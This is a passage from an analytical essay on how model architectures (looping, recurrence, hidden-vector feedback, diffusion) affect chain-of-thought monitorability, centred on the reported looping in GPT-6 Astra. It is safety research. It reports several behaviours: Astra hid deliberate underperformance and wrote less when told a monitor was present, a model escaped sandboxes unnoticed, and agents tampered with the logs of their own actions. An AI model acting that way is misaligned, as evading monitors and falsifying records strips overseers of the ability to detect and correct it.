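where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. With a width of 4,096 and a text of about a million tokens, each layer contributes 48 + 20 + 17 = 85, so 60 layers give 5,100. Shortening the text to 1,000 tokens only lowers the contribution of each layer to 75.

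The number of layers therefore matters most, and Sheffield and colleagues found a strong correlation between layer count and NLS depth across open-weight models. No open model that reasons in text had a depth above 17,000. Depth has grown roughly with the fourth root of the number of active parameters, so a model with 16 times as many is only about twice as deep. The researchers estimate that depth would double every three to four years if current trends continued. These figures aren't comparable with those of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, because Sheffield and colleagues allow more complex operations in each step, which gives Gemma 3 1B a depth of 1,954 instead of 4,490.

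### Four designs in layer steps

Because layers matter most, one can compare designs roughly by counting layer steps, where one step is one pass through one layer:

| Design | Calculation | Longest unwritten chain |
|---|---|---|
| 60 ordinary layers | 60 | 60 |
| 20 ordinary layers and a block of 40 that runs 4 times | 20 + 4 × 40 | 180 |
| A nonlinear recurrent layer over 1,000 tokens | One update per token | At least 1,000 |
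| 60 linear recurrent layers over 1,000 tokens | 60, with about log₂ 1,000 ≈ 10 rounds of combining inside each layer | About 60 |

The figure of 180 for the looped model assumes that each round has its own KV cache. If the rounds share a cache, the first round at a new token can read what the last round stored at the previous token, so the depth grows in proportion to the length of the text, as Sheffield and colleagues point out. Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling 2 Mini already runs its middle blocks three times for each token, as Xiong, Chen and colleagues note in *Attention Latent Feedback* (2026), and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reportedly may loop too.

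In a nonlinear recurrent layer, the chain of state updates continues as the model writes tokens. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the depth of a network with recurrent blocks as proportional to (L + T) log D, where L is the number of layers, T the number of tokens and D the width. A path through the network can pass through L layers and across T tokens, so with 60 layers and 1,000 tokens it can have about 1,060 steps.

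They don't treat linear recurrence separately, and applying their formula to Mamba would also give about 1,060. But their definition uses the shallowest circuit, and a circuit can combine linear updates in advance. It can merge 1,000 updates into 500, then 250, and so on, leaving one after ten rounds. Sheffield and colleagues therefore count Mamba as only moderately deeper than a transformer, even though it normally processes one token at a time when it generates text.

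These ten rounds are much smaller than layer steps. Attention also needs about ten rounds to sum the contributions of 1,000 tokens, which is the log₂ S term in the formula. Each round in Mamba takes a multiplication and an addition, so the scan adds about 20 elementary steps to the layer, compared with 10 for attention's sum. An entire transformer layer takes about 75 elementary steps.

Gated DeltaNet needs a deeper circuit because the circuit has to combine matrices. Multiplying two 128-by-128 matrices takes one step for the products and seven for the sums, so ten rounds take about 80 steps, and the 20 rounds for a million tokens take about 160. By this rough estimate, a Gated DeltaNet layer is two to three times as deep as an attention layer, although a better circuit design might reduce this. Sheffield and colleagues find that Kimi-K3, which uses Kimi Delta Attention, has much more depth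 per layer than standard transformers. They consider this somewhat concerning, but less concerning than reaching the same depth by stacking layers.

### Which problems a linear state can solve

If Mamba's state allowed long unwritten reasoning, Mamba should be able to solve problems that require many steps in a fixed order, such as tracking five balls through a series of swaps. If the first swap exchanges positions 1 and 3 and the second exchanges 3 and 5, the ball from position 1 ends up in position 5. If the same swaps happen in the opposite order, it ends up in position 3.

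Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, prove that a Mamba with a fixed number of layers can't solve the ball problem for sequences of every length, assuming a widely held conjecture in complexity theory. The same limit was already known for transformers. In Mamba, each number in the state has its own keep factor, and the product of several keep factors is the same in any order. A circuit whose depth doesn't grow with the text can compute such products. The problems that circuits of this kind can solve form the class TC⁰, and the ball problem is outside TC⁰ if the conjecture is true.

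They also trained models on a closely related problem and recorded how many layers each needed to reach 90% accuracy. A nonlinear recurrent network needed one layer at every length they tested, while Mamba and the transformer needed more layers for longer sequences. Mamba never needed more layers than the transformer, and often needed fewer, so its state does help in practice. Both also needed more layers on an easier problem within TC⁰, so the results may partly reflect what the models learned rather than what they could represent.

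A linear layer can solve the ball problem if its update can move content between entries of the state. DeltaNet's erasing step can do this. If k = (1, −1)/√2 and β = 2, then

I − β k kᵀ = [0 1; 1 0]

where the semicolon separates the rows. This matrix swaps two entries. With β = 1, the matrix would instead replace both entries with their average and lose the difference between them.

The range of β therefore affects what DeltaNet can compute. *Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?* (Merrill, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work showing that DeltaNet with fixed numerical precision can't compute whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones if β stays between 0 and 1, but can if β goes up to 2. A deployed model's ability to track state in this way may depend on details such as the range of β, which a label like "Gated DeltaNet hybrid" doesn't specify.

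Four-layer DeltaNet and RWKV-7 models can provably multiply a long sequence of 3-by-3 matrices, a problem at least as hard as tracking swaps. In experiments with models trained on sequences of up to 100 matrices and tested on up to 300, DeltaNet, RWKV-7 and a nonlinear network did well, while Mamba and the transformer did much worse. All the models also learned to decide whether a path connects two points in graphs of up to 100 points, but only the nonlinear network stayed close to perfect on larger graphs.

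The extra state-tracking ability of DeltaNet and RWKV-7 adds little depth. Merrill and colleagues prove that circuits can compute any linear recurrence almost as fast as attention, with an extra factor of only about 3 for texts of 64,000 to a million tokens. A hybrid model with such layers might therefore track a changing situation exactly without writing anything, even though its opaque serial depth remains moderate, so a monitor has to consider state tracking separately from depth.

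The same paper shows that the figure of 1,000 for nonlinear layers can be lower if the numbers in the state have few enough bits. A circuit can then simulate the network at a depth proportional to (log₂ n)² for n tokens, which is about 100 for 1,000 tokens. The standard way to do this is to tabulate what the tokens do to every possible state, which is impractical for a realistic network. A state of 1,000 numbers with 16 bits each has 2^16,000 possible values, so the table would take far more than the 10²⁶ operations that Sheffield and colleagues allow.

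However, a trained network may be easier to compute than the worst case. Danieli and colleagues needed three rounds of linear approximation for their large LSTMs and GRUs, or about 30 rounds of combining for 1,000 tokens. If the approximation preserves the model's behaviour, such a network performs far fewer sequential steps than its architecture allows.

### Feeding hidden vectors back

COCONUT, which Hao and colleagues at Meta introduced in 2024, reasons by feeding the model's final vector back in as input instead of a written token. Each vector returns to the bottom layer and passes through every layer again, so 1,000 such steps in a 60-layer model make a chain of 60 × 1,000 = 60,000 layer steps. This is far longer than the chain in a nonlinear recurrent network with the same number of layers, where each layer's state passes only to the same layer at the next step.

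A newer design produces text at the same time. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, combine the embedding e of the token just written with the previous final vector h to make the next input:

next input = (W_H h) ⊙ σ(W_G e)

W_H and W_G are learned matrices, and σ maps each number to a value between 0 and 1. The token gates the hidden vector. A token from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries at most 15.6 bits, while a vector of 2,048 numbers with 16 bits each can carry 32,768 bits.

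Wang and colleagues state that this feedback adds no depth to text generation beyond constant factors, but Sheffield and colleagues count it among the most concerning changes to an architecture. Both can be right, because an ordinary 60-layer transformer that writes 1,000 tokens also performs 60,000 layer steps in sequence, with a readable token after every 60 steps. The feedback adds a route around those tokens, so the opaque depth rises from 60 to 60,000 while the total depth stays the same.

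In experiments, one-billion-parameter models with the feedback performed close to ordinary transformers trained on about 1.5 times as many tokens. The feedback also often shortened the written reasoning, as one would expect if some of the reasoning moved into the hidden vectors.

Training details suggest the models use little of the available depth. Wang and colleagues run the model over the whole text in several passes. Each pass processes all positions in parallel, using hidden vectors from the previous pass. After about three passes, the hidden vectors and the loss hardly change. Three passes through 60 layers take 180 layer steps, so on ordinary text a computation of that depth closely approximates the full chain. However, most of the training used a single pass, and reinforcement learning on hard problems might teach a model to use longer chains.

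Developers have a practical reason to pursue such designs, because the feedback adds little computation. Xiong and colleagues fed every layer the outputs of the same and deeper layers at the previous token. This raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score on a set of benchmarks from 45.1% to 47.0%, and added only about 1.1% to the computation for each generated token. They list seven other designs from 2026 that pass hidden vectors from one token to the next. Their method trains with two passes, so feedback crosses only one token during training, although it can continue indefinitely during generation. Training therefore does little to directly reward long hidden chains.

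### DiffusionGemma

DiffusionGemma, which Google DeepMind released in 2026, generates text by filling a block of positions with random tokens and then revising all of them together in up to 48 steps. Each step passes on the current tokens and, for every position, a vector that averages token embeddings weighted by the probabilities the model predicts. If the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.6 and "dog" 0.4, the next step receives 0.6 times the embedding of "cat" plus 0.4 times that of "dog".

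Engels and colleagues calculate that the model has an opaque serial depth of up to 608,016 if these vectors count as unreadable, which is 28.6 times that of the corresponding Gemma 4 model. If the vectors count as readable, the figure is 23,571, which is 1.1 times Gemma 4's. In practice the model usually stops after 12 to 16 steps, which would reduce the higher figure to about a third.

To find out which figure is more appropriate, the researchers restricted each vector to tokens with a probability above 3%. Benchmark scores stayed the same. Even in the first steps, more than 85% of the remaining tokens were guesses at the final token in that position or a nearby one, or similar words. Monitors also did about as well on DiffusionGemma's reasoning as on Gemma 4's. One likely reason is that longer replies consist of several blocks, and the model passes only ordinary text from one block to the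 next.

Even with the restriction, the vectors keep the exact probabilities, which could carry more information than plain words. Sheffield and colleagues count the vectors as unreadable because pretraining never gave such mixtures a meaning. Researchers can apply their rule to a design before training, while Engels and colleagues had to test a finished model. They warn that extensive reinforcement learning might make the vectors much harder to read.

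Even readable intermediate steps help only if someone saves them. In one test, the model continued a number series but had to write "Gold" in place of a final digit 3. It sometimes wrote the 3 first, used it to work out later numbers, and then replaced it, so the final text didn't show a digit the model had used in its reasoning.

### Depth measures capacity, not use

Opaque serial depth is an upper limit on how many steps a model can take between readable points, and a model may use far fewer. The full-bandwidth transformer settles after three passes, and monitors can follow DiffusionGemma about as well as Gemma 4. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is a more extreme case, because its 61 layers each run two normalisation routines of about 100 steps, which add 12,200 to its NLS depth. Each routine handles only 16 numbers from earlier layers and has no learned parameters, so it can hardly contain any reasoning.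 Sheffield and colleagues call this a flaw in their measure.

A model can also learn to use spare depth without anyone intending it, as the Sokoban network did when it planned its moves in its recurrent state. Low depth doesn't prove that a model is safe either, since a model can get better at reasoning between tokens without gaining layers. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) notes that frontier models' growing ability to solve problems without written reasoning already casts doubt on chain-of-thought monitoring. It also finds that training can make written reasoning more informative, but leaves open how well this survives further training or attempts to evade the monitor.

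Sheffield and colleagues recommend depth as a complement to direct tests of monitorability. A developer can calculate depth from the design before training, whereas the tests require a finished model. For models with hidden feedback, a useful test would be to cut off the feedback after a few tokens and see which problems the model can no longer solve. The convergence that Wang and colleagues observed suggests little would change on ordinary text. It would be better to test the model on hard problems after extensive reinforcement learning, where the extra depth would help most.

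## What safety plans assume about architecture, and the case of GPT-6 Astra

Unwritten reasoning became a public controversy on September 1, 2026, two days before OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra. The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a technique behind the model's improved performance also makes it reveal less of its thinking. Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, identifies the technique as recurrent depth, or looping, and attributes the claim to an anonymous source. ("Neuralese" is a nickname for reasoning in a form that people can't read.)

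The reported recurrence is over depth, so it doesn't make Astra a state space model. Its memory of earlier tokens would still be a KV cache, so the difficulties of reading a compressed recurrent state wouldn't arise. The concern is about chain-of-thought monitoring.

### The alarm and OpenAI's reply

Several safety researchers reacted before OpenAI commented. Ryan Greenblatt, who later co-wrote Sheffield and colleagues' paper on serial depth, wrote that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". In *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step*, Kahn (2026) quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who wrote that if the report was right, OpenAI seemed to be violating "one of the few redlines that exists in the AI industry". Marcus (2026) made much the same charge in *Red Alert*.

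Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied within hours. He wrote that the depth of the computation graph of OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, "is within a factor of two of GPT-4", which was released in 2023. He also wrote that chain-of-thought monitoring is fragile and getting worse, but "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes".

His reply left much of the story open:

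| Claim or question | What is known |
|---|---|
| Astra runs some of its layers more than once per token | The Information reported it, and OpenAI has not denied it |
| OpenAI limits the looping to keep the reasoning readable | The Information reported this too, and Kahn attributes it to OpenAI researchers |
| Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's | Pachocki stated it publicly |
| Number of loops | Unknown; an outside guess is three or four |
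| Whether OpenAI could raise that number after training | Unknown |
| Whether the loops share a KV cache | Unknown |

Kahn writes as if the looping were established, but the words he quotes from Pachocki don't mention it. When Hashim's publication asked for more detail, OpenAI referred it back to Pachocki's post. On December 5, *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) still described Astra as "reportedly" looped.

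### How much a depth figure settles

Pachocki's figure limits Astra's depth but doesn't identify its design. If GPT-4 had 100 layers, for example, the limit would allow a model with 200 ordinary layers or one with 50 layers that all run four times. The machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka has argued that looping does not by itself hide reasoning. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, an essay from the day after the report, cites a similar argument that a 32-layer model looped twice is no harder to monitor than a 64-layer model without loops. The essay suggests that the looped model may be slightly easier to monitor, because repeating the same weights restricts what it can compute.

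I find this argument convincing for two models of equal depth, but Pachocki's figure doesn't show that Astra's depth will stay the same. Greenblatt replied that Astra might have a "dial", currently set to a low number of loops, that OpenAI could easily turn up. An ordinary transformer has no such dial, since making it deeper means adding and training new layers.

It is uncertain whether running more loops would help the model. According to the essay, the research model Huginn trained with 32 loops on average and still worked with 64, while other looped models became unpredictable when run for more loops than they had trained with. Loopie, the largest looped model the essay lists, has 20 billion parameters and uses only two loops. These figures are only a rough guide, because they come from a literature summary written by an AI model for the essay's author, who had not read most of the papers.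 They give some reason to doubt that developers will soon run hundreds of loops.

Pachocki didn't specify how he counted depth. A count for a single token would leave out the extra depth that a KV cache shared between loops allows.

### Monitorability in the system card

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published with the model on September 3, reports a substantial fall in chain-of-thought monitorability compared with earlier models. OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, both tested the model against its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol:

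| Test | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Follows instructions about how to word its reasoning, for reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens (OpenAI) | 60.9% | 16.1% |
| Follows instructions about its reasoning (UK AISI) | 93% | 48% |
| Longest competition maths problems it solves half the time without written reasoning, by the time people need (UK AISI) | 30.9 minutes | 3.6 minutes |
| Deliberate underperformance that a monitor of the reasoning detects, after instructions to hide it (OpenAI) | Below 11% | Nearly 100% |

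The first two rows measure controllability, a model's ability to shape its written reasoning on request. A model that can do this could in principle also hide something from a monitor. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI tested several frontier models, found that they were surprisingly bad at controlling their reasoning, and called this good news for monitoring.

Even when it was not told to hide anything, Astra also gave monitors less evidence of misbehaviour in its reasoning than Sol did. This was mostly because Astra wrote less reasoning, and sometimes none. When OpenAI compared reasoning of the same length, the gap closed in several test environments but persisted in others. In one where it persisted, a hint changed Astra's answers, but Astra wrote its reasoning as if it had reached them independently.

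Astra also responded to the mere mention of a monitor. OpenAI told it to attack a decoy system, and a monitor that read only the reasoning detected every successful attack. When OpenAI added that such a monitor was present, without asking Astra to evade it, Astra wrote far less and the monitor missed some of the attacks. A monitor that also saw Astra's actions still detected all of them.

Astra failed, however, to hide long reasoning in OpenAI's test. OpenAI gave it maths problems that it could solve only by writing at least 1,000 tokens, and told it to solve them secretly during an ordinary programming task. A monitor that saw both reasoning and actions detected this every time. OpenAI concludes that Astra probably can't disguise complex reasoning as unrelated text, so the risk is mostly limited to misbehaviour that needs little written reasoning.

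That limit is less comforting than it sounds, because Astra's capacity to reason without writing it down has grown so much. The 30.9-minute figure may be somewhat too high, since UK AISI couldn't rule out that Astra had seen some of the problems in training. UK AISI also didn't test whether Astra evades monitors.

### Architecture as a possible cause

OpenAI writes that it is "quite confident" that the changes in controllability are not differentially due to any change in architecture. It doesn't say the same about the growth in unwritten reasoning, the change that looping would most directly produce. The card's section on training doesn't mention architecture.

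By a rough estimate, a seemingly small increase in depth could explain much of the jump from 3.6 to 30.9 minutes, a factor of 8.6. The essay on Astra's architecture cites earlier work, co-written by its author, in which a model needed only about 1.3 times as many layers to double the length of the problems it could solve without writing out its reasoning. At that rate, twice as many layers would allow problems about six times as long (1.3 to the power of 2.6 is about 2, and 2 to the power of 2.6 is about 6).

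But the author isn't confident in the factor of 1.3 and expects looping to help less than adding layers. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how Astra's depth compares with Sol's. The calculation shows only that "within a factor of two" is compatible with a large change in unwritten reasoning.

A cleaner test would run the same model with different numbers of loops. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) does this with two Ouro models on eight tasks. On most tasks, the models wrote about as much with eight loops as with four, and changes in monitorability were not significantly correlated with changes in reasoning length. Astra became less monitorable mainly because it wrote less, so the Ouro results are weak evidence that extra loops alone don't have that effect. However, Ouro's developers used four loops, and a model trained to rely on eight may behave differently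 from Ouro run with eight.

### Falling monitorability without a new architecture

In November 2026, OpenAI published *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, which covers the subject Pachocki had hinted at and may be the study he meant. Its main findings are that models tend to reason better without writing out their steps when the base model (the model before any further training) has lower perplexity, and that reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase controllability. The researchers call both measures imperfect proxies for monitorability, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent.

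Reinforcement learning offers the clearest evidence that monitorability can fall without a change of architecture. According to the system card, Astra's controllability rose especially during this stage of training, while its architecture presumably stayed the same. But the architecture may have made Astra more responsive to the training, since OpenAI had not seen this rise in previous models.

*Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists several other possible causes unrelated to architecture. For example, a developer might penalise a model for suspicious reasoning and so teach it to hide that reasoning. The same can happen by accident if the reasoning leaks into what the developer grades.

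The November study doesn't rule out architecture as a cause of lost monitorability, though, because it also finds that some architectural changes improve a model's ability to reason without writing its reasoning down. The effects of perplexity and architecture also aren't entirely separate, because developers choose architectures partly to lower perplexity. The essay on Astra mentions an estimate that running the same block of layers twice is worth having 1.38 times as many parameters. If a looped model predicts text better for that reason, a study could attribute the resulting loss of monitorability to perplexity even though looping was the original cause.

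On December 2, the UK AI Security Institute published its own assessment, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), which reports that several of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening. The technical paper behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the Institute had anticipated.

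*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), published by the news site Phoenix, reports that Astra solved, without writing, maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with at most about 6 minutes for earlier models. The system card gives different estimates, but both sets show a large jump.

In another experiment, researchers told models to escape from simulated sandboxes (closed-off computing environments) while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off escaped unnoticed in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes runs in which the model refused, which made up 64% of all its runs. The monitor detected nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions.

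These results show a broad decline, and the sandbox experiment shows that it isn't confined to written reasoning. They can't show how much of the decline is due to architecture, because that would require knowing the models' designs, which frontier developers seldom publish.

### Architecture in safety plans

In their safety plans, developers are more open about relying on written reasoning than about relying on the architecture that makes it necessary. In its November study, OpenAI calls monitorability a core pillar of its safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to train or use. It says it has so far relied partly on the chain of thought for monitorability. A safety case that relies on the chain of thought assumes that the model can't do much harmful reasoning without writing it down. A change of architecture could undermine that assumption even if the rest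 of the plan stayed the same.

In the system card, OpenAI promises not to accept a further loss of monitoring "beyond a limit" unless it has new ways to show that a model's alignment carries over to new situations. It doesn't specify the limit. It is investigating alternatives, including monitors that read activations, which would need retraining and testing for each new design.

*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), a May report for the UK AI Security Institute, draws on interviews with 25 experts from frontier AI developers, governments, non-profit organisations and universities. It covers three kinds of oversight: auditing models before release, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents afterwards. It warns that the foundations of oversight are likely to erode unless someone intervenes.

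Losing readable reasoning would affect all three kinds. OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July, and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Kahn that reading their chains of thought was one of the few ways to reconstruct what had happened.

In 2025, Korbak and colleagues recommended that developers consider how their development decisions affect monitorability. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Pachocki was one of Korbak's co-authors. The recommendation doesn't prohibit any design, so the "redline" that Adler accused OpenAI of violating was at most an informal norm.

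### Proposals for disclosure

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has proposed that AI companies disclose how far their architectures allow hidden reasoning and hidden communication. The paper by Sheffield and colleagues provides a measure for this, NLS depth, which a company could publish without revealing every detail of a design. They also want companies to disclose when they train a model on the outputs of one with much greater depth, because the shallower model might learn skills it couldn't have developed on its own, such as hiding messages in ordinary text.

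Their measure applies to the way a company intends to run the model, so for a looped model it would leave Greenblatt's question about the dial unanswered. A useful disclosure would also include the highest number of loops used in training and how well the model performs with more loops than that.

Other proposals focus on the finished model. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) sets out a chain of five conditions that monitoring depends on and proposes an indicator for each. The last condition, that the monitor recognises harm, fails if the monitor is too weak or colludes with the model. If several indicators worsen together, the earliest one in the chain shows where monitoring first failed. Draganover asks all leading developers to follow OpenAI in publishing how perplexity relates to unwritten reasoning in their models.

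I think both kinds of disclosure are necessary. A depth figure wouldn't have shown the effect of reinforcement learning on Astra's controllability, and outsiders can't learn from tests on a finished model whether a small change in settings would make the model much deeper.

European rules may already require some of this. Constantin writes that under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, the reporting that the 2025 paper asked for becomes a filing to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator. A filing would help regulators ask the right questions, but outside researchers would learn little unless the company or the AI Office published the relevant parts.

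### Whether to treat opaque recurrence as a red line

Those who want a red line worry mainly about the precedent. Several experts told Kahn they were less concerned about Astra's own reasoning than about rivals following with ever deeper models. Hashim reports that some researchers consider any step that weakens monitorability unacceptable for this reason. Winter (2026) similarly argues in *Suspicious Minds* that, for AI in general, gains in capability must not come at the expense of scrutability.

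A rule about architecture is also easier to follow than one that limits improvements in perplexity. A developer chooses the architecture before training, so it can decide not to build a model that reasons at length in hidden vectors. Improving perplexity, however, is close to the whole purpose of pretraining.

The Hugging Face incident strengthened the case because it suggested that a model may need less hidden reasoning to escape oversight than researchers had assumed. The agents had tampered with the records of their own actions. Greenblatt argues that extensive hidden reasoning would have made constructing a false account of events much more feasible. According to the essay, twice GPT-4's depth would probably not be enough for a robust deception of this kind, but 10 or 20 times might be.

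The case against a red line is that it could prohibit the wrong thing, because monitorability is falling for other reasons. A company that avoided recurrence might get credit for safety while its models became just as hard to monitor. Compliance would also be expensive if looping really is worth 1.38 times as many parameters, which would give companies that ignored the rule an advantage.

People who agree that depth is the right quantity to limit disagree about where to set the limit. The essay describes a proposal by the researcher Fabien Roger to regard a model as reasoning mainly in text if it never takes more than 100,000 serial operations without passing through words. He estimates that one pass through GPT-3 takes about 400, so about 250 loops would stay within the limit. He counts operations differently from Sheffield and colleagues. Specialists in circuit complexity told the safety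 researcher Geoffrey Irving that a depth limit is useful only if it is very low, and he calls a limit in the hundreds "a fake bound". The essay assumes he means layers, in which case existing transformers may already be too deep for the limit to guarantee much.

A red line against all recurrence would be a mistake, because it would rule out hybrids with Mamba or Gated DeltaNet layers, which add only moderate depth, but allow an ordinary transformer with any number of layers. The strongest candidate for a ban is feeding hidden vectors from one token to the next, which lets a model take so many sequential steps without writing them out that almost any depth limit would exclude it. A model with three or four loops is close enough to an ordinary transformer that whether it is allowed would depend on the exact limit, and researchers don't yet have the evidence to set one.
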